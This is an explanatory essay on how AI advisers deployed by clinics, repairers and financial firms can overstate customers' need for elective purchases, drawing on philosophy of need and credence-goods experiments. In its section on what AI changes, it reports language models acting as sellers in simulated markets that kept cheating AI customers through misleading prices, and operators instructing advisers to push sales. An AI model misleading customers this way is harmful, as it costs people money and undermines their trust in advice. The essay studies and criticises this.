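# How AI advisers deployed by sellers can present optional purchases as necessary

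## What does it mean to present a want as a need?

Cosmetic clinics, financial firms, home-repair companies and other businesses now use AI to advise their customers. Much of what they sell is elective, meaning the customer can decline or postpone it without serious harm. The adviser may be a chatbot on a company's website or software that analyzes a photograph or an X-ray, and it often advises on whether the customer should buy anything. Customers often cannot check this advice, and for some purchases, which economists call credence goods, they cannot tell even afterwards whether the purchase was necessary. The adviser can err by presenting an optional purchase as necessary or by omitting one the customer needs.

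The developer is the company that trains the AI model, the operator is the business that deploys it as an adviser, and the customer is the person who receives the advice and pays for any resulting purchases. Most chat advisers run on a language model, an AI system that produces text. The operator directs the model through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer normally never sees.

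### Four replies about a water heater

A customer with a working 12-year-old water heater might ask a plumbing company's AI adviser whether she should do anything about it. The adviser could reply "You could replace it", "You should replace it", "You need to replace it" or "You need to replace it this week."

Someone who says "could" claims only that replacing the heater is possible and not absurd. "Should" means that replacing it is better on balance than waiting, though a sensible owner might still wait. "Need to" rules out waiting. In *Needing and Necessity*, the philosopher Guy Fletcher puts "needs" in the same class as "must" and points out that a speaker can use it to strengthen a "should", as in "You should give it back. In fact you need to do so." Fletcher borrows an analysis from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, on which a claim of strong necessity describes what holds in every possibility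 that meets some standard. On that reading, "you need to replace it" means that the owner has a new heater in every future that goes acceptably for them, and the fourth reply adds that they have it by the weekend.

Some professions tie words like "must" and "should" to the strength of the evidence. The protocol for *Evidence-based guidelines for physiotherapy management of patients with multiple myeloma* reserves "must" for actions that are backed by strong evidence and might cause harm if neglected. It allows "should" when the evidence is strong or moderate, and "may" or "could" when it is weak. According to *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation*, "should" was the most common of these verbs in UK veterinary guidelines on antimicrobials, and readers are likely to disagree more about how much it obliges them than about how much "must" does. A seller can therefore use "should" to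 press a buyer quite hard while committing to little that anyone could check.

The State of Vermont gives water heaters an average life of about 10 to 15 years, and says that replacing one towards the end of its life can avoid a costly clean-up. *When Should You Replace Your Water Heater?*, from the US government's energy-efficiency programme ENERGY STAR, advises owners to consider replacement once the unit is more than ten years old, to avoid an emergency decision. Kentucky Living's *Water heater woes* adds that sediment or water on the floor could mean the heater will soon fail. For a heater of this age, an adviser can therefore safely say "could" or "you should start planning". "You should replace it now" is arguable, and depends partly on what a leak would ruin. Age alone does not support "need to", and adding "this week" would require further evidence, such as water on the floor.

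### Needs depend on aims

In this section, a customer "needs" a purchase for some aim if no less burdensome option, including doing nothing, would achieve that aim well enough. The burden includes trouble and discomfort as well as money.

People usually say that something is needed without saying what for. Brandon argues in *The Philosophy of Need* that "A needs X" always leaves out what X is for, much as "to the left of" leaves out a point of view. One of Brandon's examples also shows that a cheaper repair can make a purchase unnecessary. Brandon seemed to need a new bulb holder to fix a table lamp, until an electrician glued up the crack in the lamp. Leaving out the aim is mostly harmless, but it causes trouble when speaker and hearer fill it in differently, because hearers tend to accept the statement on the assumption that there is a satisfactory way to complete it. The owner of the water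 heater may complete "you need to replace it" with "or the basement will flood", while the seller may be able to defend it only with "if you want the most efficient model".

Other philosophers think that some claims of need are complete without a stated purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* contrasts "Mary needs a hat", where it makes sense to ask what for, with "the baby needs its diaper changed", where the question would be bizarre. David Wiggins, in "Claims of Need", concluded that the word also has a categorical sense with the purpose built into its meaning, in which people need what they must have to avoid harm. Brian Barry disagreed, holding that a need always gets its importance from some further end. Brandon agrees with Barry about the word's meaning but concedes that when a speaker names no aim and the hearer cannot guess a special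 one, the hearer assumes the aim is survival or avoiding harm. This concession matters more for commercial advice than the dispute does, because on either account a bare "you need this" sounds like a warning of harm, even when the seller has only a preference in mind.

In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, Harry Frankfurt separated three kinds of need: needs that serve a desire the person could choose not to have; needs that serve a desire the person cannot give up, such as an addiction; and needs that have nothing to do with desire, such as a sick person's need for medicine. On his account, going without harms the person only in the last two cases, and those needs have special moral force. Someone who wants whiter teeth for a wedding has a need of the first kind. That is a good reason to buy whitening, and an adviser may say so if it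 also states the aim, as in "for the shade you want, you need a professional treatment." Without the first half of that sentence, a chosen aim starts to sound like a medical one. Lasting distress about a scar is harder to classify, since the person may be unable to stop minding, and going without treatment could then be a real harm.

Wiggins also distinguished the gravity of the harm an unmet need causes from the need's urgency. Either can be high while the other is low. Needs also vary in how entrenched they are, meaning how much they resist change, and in how substitutable they are, meaning how readily something else would do. The owner's need for hot water is fairly entrenched, but her need for this particular purchase is highly substitutable because her current heater still works.

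### Needing protection from something that may not happen

A person may need to replace a heater that still works. People need seatbelts and fire insurance even though most journeys and most years pass without an accident. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) uses such cases to object to Wiggins, who holds that a person needs something only if they will be harmed without it. Colton imagines a bomb with a 70% chance of going off soon. People need to stay away from it, even though someone who went near it might come to no harm.

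Colton's replacement uses expected values. A person needs something if it is now highly probable that, when the time comes, having it would improve their prospects in two ways: it would make some period of their life less unsatisfactory, and it would make their life from now on better overall. The first condition excludes pure luxuries, and the second excludes protection that costs more than it is worth. Anyone selling warranties or insurance has reason to ignore the second condition. For the water heater, the chance of a leak and the damage it would do must outweigh the loss of some years' use of a working appliance.

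Ignorance also complicates what counts as a need. Colton describes a person who has drunk from one of two cups and then learns that one of them held poison. Before anyone knows which cup it was, that person has some kind of need for an antidote. Colton classes it as a need relative to the goal of improving one's odds given what one knows. An AI adviser that cannot see the tank is in a similar position on the owner's behalf, and the sensible response is to find out more first. She can look for rust or water on the floor for free, and until she has, a cheaper option than replacement remains open.

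The "no cheaper course" clause deals with another difficulty that Colton raises. A person stranded in a cold desert seems to need each of a campfire, warm clothes and a dune buggy to drive to safety, yet none of these is strictly necessary, since any of the others would do. Under the definition above, a purchase can still be a need if a more expensive alternative would do, but not if a cheaper one would. The test is what the cheaper course would probably achieve, so the customer does not have to have tried it first. *Medical need and health need* criticises an influential view that something counts as a medical need only after other approaches have been tried.

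### Overstated need and its six forms

Overstated need is advice that states or implies that a purchase is more necessary or more urgent than the evidence supports. Advice is judged against the evidence available when it was given. If an adviser says on Monday "you need to replace your heater this week" and nothing at that point suggests the heater will fail, the advice overstates the need even if the heater bursts on Thursday. The definition does not depend on motive, so it can be applied to software without deciding whether software has motives.

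Because a claim of need has several parts, it can be inflated in several places. The example sentences below are invented.

| Way of overstating need | Example | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a normal feature as a defect | "Those lines across your neck are collagen failure and need correction." | The customer's present condition |
| Lowering the threshold for action | "Any water heater over eight years old needs replacing." | What counts as "well enough" |
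| Exaggerating a risk | "Without this cover, one illness will cost you your house." | The likelihood or size of the harm |
| Inventing urgency | "Your roof won't last the month, so you need to book by Friday." | The time available |
| Leaving out the do-nothing option | "For eyelids like yours there are two choices, filler or surgery." | The list of cheaper courses |
| Replacing the customer's aim with another | To someone saving for a house deposit due next year: "To build real wealth you need our growth fund." | The aim itself |

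Medicine has a long history of gradually redescribing ordinary conditions as medical problems, a process called medicalization. The threshold for what counts as a need is perhaps the easiest part to move unnoticed, because there is no agreement on where it belongs. Philosophers have proposed survival, a minimally decent life and full flourishing. Survival is clearly too low. Fletcher describes Felipe, whose life is going very well until he contracts an illness that would leave him in moderate pain for long periods, without killing him or depriving him of his agency. When Felipe says he needs a transplant, he seems to be right. Colton suggests that in ordinary speech the line falls roughly where a life is going well, above "okay" and below "great", which leaves a seller plenty of room to present an optional purchase as necessary.

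Marketing copy can recommend replacing a product that may have years of use left. YES!'s *What is the life expectancy of your water heater?*, a page from a home-services company, gives the average life of a heater as six to 15 years and recommends replacement every seven to eight. A customer who replaces a heater at eight years does so two years before the low end of Vermont's range and, by the company's own figures, may give up as many as seven years of use. Someone who dreads leaks might accept that trade-off, but an adviser that turns the recommendation into "your heater needs replacing" hides that choice from the customer.

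An adviser can overstate need by omission, without saying anything false. It may describe filler and surgery for hooded eyelids accurately, including their prices and risks, but if it never mentions the option of having neither, the customer can come away believing that she has to pick one. An adviser can also replace the customer's aim while saying only true things, as when she asks how to look less tired and it tells her how to look younger. Brandon reports a similar example from Wiggins's arguments with road planners, who said that people needed motorways. Wiggins thought the underlying need was for access to places like shops, and that "mobility" was the wrong name for it. If the need is called mobility, roads are the obvious answer, whereas access might mean putting the shops closer.

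### The opposite error, and some neighbours

Suppose the same owner mentions that her hot water has turned rusty and that there is a damp patch under the tank. The adviser replies that heaters of that age often have years left in them. This is a missed need, which means the advice fails to report a purchase or treatment the customer needs. The adviser can misstate the same parts of the claim in the opposite direction. It may call a defect normal, set the threshold for action too high, play down a risk or a deadline, or mention waiting as though it had no drawbacks. A missed need may also cost the customer more than an overstated one, since a flooded basement can easily cost more than replacing a heater early. An adviser that never recommended anything would never overstate a need, but it would be dangerous to rely on because it would miss every real one.

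A customer who leaves a conversation more worried than she entered it has not necessarily been misled. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, stresses that a person can have a need without knowing it. If, for example, her tank is corroding and nobody has told her, "you need to deal with this now" is correct, even if the operator profits from the sale.

Overcharging is different from presenting a want as a need. A plumber who bills double for a heater that has failed has taken too much money for something the customer needed. A seller can do both by insisting on a larger or more expensive version than the job requires. Telling someone who lives alone "you need the 80-gallon model" overstates need, because a cheaper tank would do. Promoting the operator's preferred brand to a customer who has already decided to buy is also different. It may cost her money, but it doesn't address whether she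 should buy at all. It overstates need only if the adviser claims that nothing else will work.

### Can anyone but the customer say what the customer needs?

One objection is that if needs depend on aims, and the aims are the customer's, then an outsider who calls a purchase unnecessary is just replacing the customer's priorities with other ones. James Griffin's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, gives the objection some force. A group of scholars must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment for their health. The equipment looks like the need and the library like a desire, yet the scholars care more about the library, and it would be odd to insist that they take the equipment. The objection also fits how people ordinarily think about needs. Three preregistered studies in *Broad, subjective, relative* found that most people treat even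 basic needs as at least partly subjective and at least partly relative.

The objection is right about aims, but it does not apply to means. A homeowner decides for herself whether she cares more about saving money or about never having to think about her basement, and how much risk she can live with. But her preferences don't affect whether a 12-year-old tank with no rust and a dry floor is likely to fail this month. If she tells the adviser that she cannot bear any avoidable risk of a leak, "then you need to replace it" may well be true. The same words are an overstatement if the adviser supplied that aim for her, or got her to adopt it by exaggerating the odds of a leak.

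McLeod argues that people cannot feel their own needs, so feeling does not give them special authority over what they need. They feel thirst, pain or urges, which are at best symptoms of a need. A medicine can cause thirst in someone who has no need of water, and a patient with a stomach injury may feel a strong urge to drink when drinking would be the wrong thing to do. People learn what they need by inference and from what others tell them, much as they learn that they are ill. McLeod notes that the opposite view is politically attractive because it would make patients the best judges of their own needs and so guard against paternalism, but thinks this gives people a motive to believe the view without giving them a reason to think it true.

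The customer asked about the heater because she did not know the answer. If McLeod is right, she is the authority on what she wants but relies on others for much of what she knows about how to get it.

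## Why can a seller who also advises gain by overstating need?

A plumber who advises the owner of a 12-year-old water heater knows more than she does about how soon it will fail, and usually earns money only if she buys something. Such services are credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after buying them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to an older classification that sorted goods by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them in the shop and wine by drinking it. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who changes brake shoes too early. The driver never learns whether the job was necessary, because the new shoes work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty.

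### Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging

Early models of these markets often contradicted one another, partly because they dealt with different kinds of cheating. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought them into a single model with three kinds of fraud. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates these with a broken cooler in a car. Overtreatment is replacing the whole cooler when a new gasket would fix it. Overcharging is fitting a gasket but billing for a cooler. Undertreatment is changing only the gasket when the cooler needs replacing, so the leak soon returns.

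To overtreat or overcharge the owner, the mechanic first has to overstate her need by persuading her that she needs a new cooler. Undertreatment involves missing a need she does have. She is likely to notice only undertreatment, because after overtreatment or overcharging she drives away in a working car.

### A market in numbers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, built a laboratory version of this market, and later experiments have used the same numbers. Each customer has a problem that is small or large with equal probability. She does not know which, but the seller learns this from a free, perfectly accurate diagnosis. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only a small problem, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. A customer who stays out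 of the market gets 1.6.

Suppose the seller charges 4 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, and the customer can see which one she gets. The seller earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 3 on the expensive one, so telling a customer with a small problem that it is large brings in 1 more. The customer pays 5 more for the same result, of which 1 is the seller's extra profit and 4 is spent on unnecessary work.

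At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns a margin of 2 on either treatment and gains nothing by lying. If the price of the expensive treatment drops to 7, the seller is tempted to understate need, because giving the cheap treatment to people with large problems now earns more.

| Prices | Seller's margins | What pays the seller best | Customer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 2 and 3 | The expensive treatment for everyone | 10 − 9 = 1 |
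| 4 and 8 | 2 and 2 | No difference | 10 − 6 = 4, with an honest seller |
| 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | The cheap treatment for everyone | 5 − 4 = 1 |

A customer who understands the margins would rather keep her 1.6 than accept the prices in the top or bottom row. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that sellers therefore have a reason to post equal margins, because customers will then trust the diagnosis. Their result depends on strong assumptions, including that customers know what each treatment costs the seller.

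It also depends on the seller committing to both prices in advance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a model by Hugh Richardson in which the seller commits only to a basic price. After the diagnosis, the seller says the basic treatment will not be enough and names a price for an upgrade. The customer is willing to pay extra because she knows she might have a serious problem. The seller therefore gains by recommending the upgrade to everyone.

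### What verifiability and liability prevent

A market has verifiability when customers can observe and prove which treatment they received. This rules out overcharging. Without it, a seller with prices of 4 and 9 would not overtreat anyone, because giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one earns 7 instead of 3. Overtreatment becomes attractive once customers can check which treatment they got, for example by asking a mechanic for the old parts. Many elective purchases are easy to verify in this sense. A homeowner can see that she has a new water heater, but not whether she needed one.

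Liability means that the seller must provide a treatment good enough to solve the customer's problem. This rules out undertreatment but not overtreatment, because an unnecessarily expensive treatment also solves the problem and gives the customer no failure to complain about. When diagnoses are uncertain, liability can even encourage overtreatment because, as Dulleck and colleagues point out, a seller who could be sued for doing too little has a reason to do more than necessary. With both rules in force, overtreatment is the only one of the three frauds still possible, and only the margins can discourage it.

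When Dulleck and colleagues tested the market in an experiment with 936 students, liability worked about as well as theory predicted, but verifiability hardly helped. Markets with neither rule achieved 18% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 16% under verifiability alone and 84% under liability alone. Under verifiability, sellers erred mostly by undertreating. They gave the cheap treatment to 60% of customers with large problems and overtreated only 5% of those with small ones. About 95% of the price lists they chose had a higher margin on the cheap treatment.

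Equal margins did not guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, sellers overtreated 38% of small problems although they gained nothing by it. Such prices were rare, so the figure is based on few cases. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that some sellers disliked ending up worse off than their customers. Honest treatment of a small problem leaves the customer with 6 and the seller with 2, while overtreatment leaves both with 2.

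Overtreatment seems to be a much bigger problem in medicine than in this experiment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest this is because doctors often do not set their own prices, their diagnoses are uncertain, and insurers pay much of the bill. Obradovits and Plaickner (2023), in *Searching for Treatment*, also call overtreatment common but hard to explain when sellers set prices freely. The explanation may be simpler for elective services, where many people who ask for advice have no problem to treat.

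### When the customer has no problem

Every customer in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's basic model has a problem and knows it. Suppose the market also contains customers with nothing wrong, such as a homeowner whose heater works properly. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment and 0 from saying "you need nothing." With equal margins, the seller has no reason to prefer one treatment to the other, but still has a reason to sell one of them. A customer who needs neither loses 4 by buying the cheap treatment and 8 by buying the expensive one.

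Overstating need can also hurt customers with real problems. Suppose a third of customers have no problem, a third have a small one and a third have a large one. With honest advice at prices of 4 and 8, entering the market is worth (0 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 on average, or about 2.7, which is more than the 1.6 a customer gets by staying out. If the seller sells the cheap treatment to everyone who needs nothing, the average falls to (−4 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.3. A customer who expects this does better to stay out, and if she has a large problem, it goes untreated.

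A seller has no financial reason to overstate need if it earns the same amount whatever it advises. It earns nothing from treatment when it tells a customer that none is needed, so its margin on both treatments must also be zero. The seller would charge for the treatments at cost, 2 and 6, and earn its income from a flat diagnosis fee that the customer pays whatever the answer. Competition could lead to such prices. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competing sellers cut their treatment margins to zero, and the customer bears the cost of diagnosis separately. When the consultation is free, however, the seller's whole income depends on a sale.

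Zero margins remove the gain from lying but do not give the seller a positive reason to be honest. The sellers who overtreated at 4 and 8 show that this difference can matter. A flat fee does not reward careful diagnosis either, because the seller collects it even after a quick glance.

The seller could instead charge one fixed price to cover whatever the diagnosis reveals. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a model by Curtis Taylor in which the owner of a durable good can never tell whether it is healthy or diseased, and the expert's fixed price works like insurance. The expert then earns nothing by inventing a disease. But treating a real one costs money, so without liability, only the hope of repeat business would give the expert a reason to treat it. A fixed price therefore replaces the incentive to overstate need with an incentive to overlook it. It also gives owners less reason to look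 after their goods.

Some people want an elective service whether or not they need it. If whitening is worth 6 to a customer and the price is 4, she benefits from buying it, and an honest adviser can say "you don't need this, but you might like it" and still make the sale. The gain from overstating need therefore comes from the additional customers it persuades. Suppose 30 out of 100 customers buy a treatment when the adviser calls it optional, and 70 buy it when the adviser calls it necessary. With a margin of 2 per sale, overstating need earns the seller an extra 80.

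### Supplier-induced demand in health care

Health economists call it supplier-induced demand when patients buy more care because of their doctors' advice, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer use the term as a synonym for overtreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer quote a classic 1978 estimate by Victor Fuchs that a 10% higher ratio of surgeons to population results in about 3% more operations, other things being equal. They also cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

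Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that MRI orders in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, rose sharply after doctors who were not radiologists acquired scanners and could bill for the scans themselves. Another study of Medicare found that doctors supplied more care where fees were higher, especially care over which they had the most discretion.

Economists disagree about how much of this is induced demand. Surgeons may settle where people want more operations, and shorter waits in areas with more surgeons could lead patients to seek operations they would otherwise have put off. Doctors' families may be healthier than other families, or more wary of surgery. These explanations fit the findings on fees less well, but a doctor who does more for a higher fee may be treating patients who previously went without care they needed. Counting operations is not enough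 to show how much demand is induced, because that depends on what each patient needed. Field experiments avoid this problem by sending sellers customers whose condition the researchers already know.

### Separate advice, second opinions and reputation

If the profit on a sale distorts the advice, one remedy is to have different people advise and sell, as when doctors prescribe drugs and separate pharmacies sell them. This is less practical where diagnosis and treatment overlap. A mechanic who has opened a gearbox to find the fault can repair it on the spot, whereas another garage would have to open it again.

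In a laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, one participant played the doctor who diagnosed the patient and another played the doctor who provided treatment. This separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the 5% gain in overall efficiency was not statistically significant. Experiments on doctors' pay found a similar trade-off. Participants provided too much treatment when they earned a fee for each service and too little when they received a fixed sum per patient.

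Separating advice from sales also achieves little if the adviser takes a commission from the seller, as some financial advisers do. Telling customers about the commission may not help. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite work suggesting that disclosure can make advice more biased and customers less likely to reject it.

A second opinion can expose an exaggerated need, but only if the second adviser is more honest than the first. In some theoretical models, every seller exaggerates and no customer looks further, because the next seller would exaggerate too. But Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an experiment by Mimra and colleagues in which sellers earned more on the expensive treatment, and giving customers the option of a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. The market became more efficient only when second opinions were cheap.

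Germany has entitled patients to a free second opinion before certain operations since 2016, and some Swiss insurers give a 10 to 15% discount to customers who commit to getting one. A customer with no problem, however, needs a second opinion from someone who earns nothing from the sale, because another seller has the same reason to find something wrong.

Reputation is a weak defence against overtreatment because the victims usually leave satisfied. When Dulleck and colleagues let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, overcharging fell from 88% to 62% in markets with neither liability nor verifiability. In markets with verifiability, however, overtreatment rose from 5% to 12%, and it reached 19% when sellers also competed for customers. One possible reason is that customers can punish a seller for doing too little but rarely find out when a seller has done too much. In a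 field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, car mechanics with a prospect of repeat business were no more honest about repairs, although they charged 37% less for the diagnosis, the one part of the bill that does not depend on finding a fault.

### What AI changes

An AI adviser costs very little per conversation, so an operator can advise many people who would never have paid for a consultation, including many with no problem. Cheap advice also makes it harder to charge a flat fee for diagnosis, so the operator has to earn most of its income from sales. Second opinions should become cheaper too, and in the laboratory they improved the market when they were cheap. But a customer who consults the chatbots of three competing clinics is still getting advice only from sellers.

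The operator can write the adviser's aim into its system prompt and could show it to customers, whereas a human seller's motives are difficult to state and harder to prove. In Erlei's (2025) experiments with language models as sellers, reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, showing customers the seller's aim made the market much more efficient, and hiding it removed the gain.

A language model is also likely to apply a commercial aim more consistently than a sales team. In Dulleck and colleagues' markets with neither rule, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have earned them more. Sellers like these reduce the effect of a bad incentive in an ordinary business. If the operator replaces them with one model and one system prompt, an instruction to push sales can affect every conversation, as can an instruction to tell people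 when they need nothing.

Customers may use AI advisers of their own, but these do not necessarily account for the seller's incentives. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated the market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both sellers and customers. The AI customers looked for low prices and ignored the margins, so sellers could keep cheating them over 16 rounds. For example, prices of 3 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one look better than 4 and 8, but they give the seller margins of 1 and 2, and so a reason to sell everyone the expensive treatment. The customer then pays 8 every time, when an honest seller with prices of 4 and 8 would have charged her 6 on average. Newer models may be better at spotting this.

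An adviser that could judge the customer's condition would be more useful than one that only compares prices, but the adviser's extra knowledge does not protect every customer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a laboratory experiment in which sellers could see how likely each customer was to have a serious problem. The sellers cheated high-risk customers more often, as theory predicts, because those customers are more willing to believe bad news.

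Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe a field experiment on computer repairs in Germany. Customers who offered a correct guess about the fault paid about the same as those who offered none, while those who offered a wrong guess paid about twice as much. Similarly, if a homeowner tells a plumber that her chatbot suspects a failing tank, the plumber may agree even if the tank is fine.

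## How did human sellers turn optional purchases into needs?

A trade or profession can change what people in general count as a problem, a practice that sociologists and medical writers have documented mostly in medicine. An individual seller can also tell a customer that she has a problem when she does not, which economists have measured in field experiments.

### Ordinary conditions as diseases

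The sociologist Peter Conrad's *The Medicalization of Society* (2007) includes baldness and the shortness of otherwise healthy children among its examples of medicalization. Conrad and Joseph Schneider had earlier distinguished three levels at which this happens. At the conceptual level, a profession adopts a medical vocabulary for a problem. At the institutional level, organisations adopt a medical approach to it. At the interactional level, a doctor tells a particular patient that the problem is medical. A clinic's adviser who calls the lines on a customer's neck "collagen failure" is working at the interactional level, usually with a vocabulary that others have already made respectable.

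Conrad thought that doctors had once been the main force behind medicalization and that drug companies, insurers and patients had since become more important. Patients sometimes campaign for a diagnosis because it brings them recognition or insurance cover. He used "medicalization" neutrally, so it also covers conditions such as epilepsy, which almost everyone agrees doctors should treat.

In *Disease-Mongers* (1992), the journalist Lynn Payer popularized the critics' term "disease mongering", which she described as "trying to convince essentially well people that they are sick", or slightly sick people that they are very ill. Several of the tactics she listed match the forms of overstated need set out earlier. Sellers imply that something is wrong with a normal function, claim that people are suffering when they may not be, and treat a common symptom as the sign of a serious disease.

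In *Selling sickness* (2002), Ray Moynihan, Iona Heath and David Henry gave the example of finasteride, Merck's hair-growth drug. Around the time Australia approved it, newspapers there ran stories about the emotional trauma of hair loss. One reported a study in which a third of men had lost some hair, quoted worried experts, and mentioned a new International Hair Study Institute. Merck had paid for the study and the institute, and its public relations firm had supplied the experts. A man who read this coverage might have believed he had a condition before he asked a doctor about his hair.

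### The plastic surgeons' submission of 1982

In January 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to put silicone breast implants in its strictest class of medical device, which would eventually require manufacturers to prove them safe and effective. In comments sent that July, the American Society of Plastic and Reconstructive Surgeons, whose members implanted them, called small breasts deformities and wrote that "these deformities are really a disease". The society said that in most patients the disease led to feelings of inadequacy, low self-confidence and a distorted body image, and that enlargement was therefore "often very necessary" for the patient's quality of life.

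The argument matters in a dispute over regulation because a regulator will accept more risk from a treatment for a disease than from a cosmetic procedure. It also rests on a biased sample, because surgeons seldom meet women who aren't unhappy enough about their breasts to consult one. What is true of "most patients" may therefore be false of most women with small breasts, yet the word "disease" covers them all. Even if a woman's distress is real, it still has to be shown that surgery is the least burdensome way to relieve it.

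The FDA put breast implants in its strictest regulatory class in 1988. In 1992 it restricted silicone-gel implants because of doubts about their safety. It still allowed them for reconstruction after breast cancer but largely stopped their use for enlargement. In effect, the agency treated the same product as closer to a need for women who wanted reconstruction than for women who wanted enlargement.

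The surgeons were partly right, however. Some people suffer badly from features that others dismiss as trivial, and a doctor who calls their wish for treatment vanity may miss a need. Ageing has also been an excuse for neglect. Doctors long regarded thinning bones as a normal part of growing old, although the hip fractures that follow can disable or kill. Moynihan, Heath and Henry used osteoporosis as an example of a risk that companies were selling as a disease. Both views can be right. A drug well worth taking for a woman of 80 who has already broken a wrist may do almost nothing for a healthy woman of 55, so the diagnosis alone is not enough to tell whether either of them needs it.

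### One patient and 180 dentists

It is easier to see what sellers tell one person whose condition is known than to decide whether a whole category of customers needs something. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent a man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich during 2016. He had early decay between two teeth that had not spread beyond the enamel. Four dentists helping with the study examined him and independently agreed that he should keep brushing and have the tooth checked in a year. Swiss dental guidelines also advised against drilling. He took the same X-ray to every appointment and asked for a diagnosis, a recommendation and, if the dentist proposed treatment, a price.

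Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about $550), and adults in Switzerland pay for most dental care themselves. An unnecessary filling also removes healthy tooth and can raise the risk of later decay. A second X-ray after the study showed that the patch had not grown.

The 50 dentists did not agree with each other either. They proposed anything from one to six fillings and named 13 different teeth between them. If they had all wanted to fill the same tooth, a preference for treating decay early might have explained it. The patient's two even smaller patches and a harmless shadow under an old filling can explain only some of the 13.

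Dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend an unnecessary filling. The average wait for an appointment was 6.2 working days with dentists who recommended one and 9.8 with those who didn't. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary recommendation. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. Among dentists with informative websites, 43% of those licensed for 18 years or less recommended a filling, compared with 15% of those licensed for longer. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that younger dentists use these sites to build up a practice, so they may have more empty appointments to fill. These are all correlations, and some dentists may have free time because patients avoid those who are bad at their work.

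The researchers varied how wealthy the patient looked. On half the visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch and said he was a translator at a bank. On the rest he wore cheap clothes, carried an old backpack and said he was a student. When he gave no sign of seeking other advice, 38% of dentists recommended fillings when he posed as the student, compared with 20% when he posed as the translator. One would expect the opposite if dentists were simply targeting patients with money.

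On half the visits he also mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists gave free opinions and was waiting for an answer. This did not significantly reduce unnecessary recommendations. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, in *Reveal it or conceal it*, found much the same in computer repair, where telling the shop about another expert's opinion neither improved the repairs nor lowered the average price. Showing some relevant knowledge can work better. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an experiment in Chinese hospitals in which patients with flu-like complaints received a prescription 39% of the time if they showed that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics, compared with 64% for other patients. However, a patient can look up whether flu calls for antibiotics more easily than whether a particular tooth needs a filling, which is not a general fact.

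A second opinion can still be worth paying for. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients need a filling, and that dentists always spot a real need but also recommend a filling to 28% of everyone else. Dentists would then recommend fillings to the 20 patients who need one and about 22 who don't. If all 42 consult another dentist at 93 francs each, the average fee in the study, they spend about 3,900 francs. The second dentist would spare about 16 of the 22 an unnecessary treatment costing 535 francs, saving roughly 8,600 francs in total. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, the second visit pays for itself as long as fewer than 47% of patients need a filling, or fewer than 32% if the patient's time and trouble are valued at 50 francs. This assumes that the second dentist does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

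Gottschalk and colleagues could not use this method to test whether dentists miss needed treatment, because they would have had to leave a patient with real decay untreated for months.

### Repairs to cars, computers and houses

Tests of repairers can check for both unnecessary recommendations and missed faults, because nobody is harmed when a garage overlooks a fault that a researcher planted. Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, sent researchers undercover to garages with a test car. Garages often recommended unnecessary work and often missed work that the car needed. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, mechanics were no more honest when they could hope for repeat business.

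Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter tested whether repairers do more when somebody else is paying. According to the University of Cologne press release *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), they took identical computers with the same destroyed memory to 61 randomly chosen repair shops in Austria. The fault should take half an hour to fix. Every customer asked for a receipt, and some explained that they needed it because their insurance would cover the cost. The average bill was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it.

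Most of the difference came from overcharging. On the 27 invoices that stated hours, shops billed for an average of 33 minutes without insurance and 61 minutes with it, and the extra time accounted for about 70% of the increase. Overstating the need for repairs contributed less. Five of the shops that had heard about the insurance made useless extra repairs, and those bills averaged €200.58. Billing for parts that were never fitted seems unrelated to insurance, since TechSpot reports that four shops did it, two in each group.

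Three more shops said that the computer was beyond repair or that a new one would be cheaper. The researchers left these shops out of the price comparison, but this advice may be the most expensive mistake for a customer, who would buy a new computer instead of a short repair. It is unclear whether the shops were incompetent or hoping to sell a replacement.

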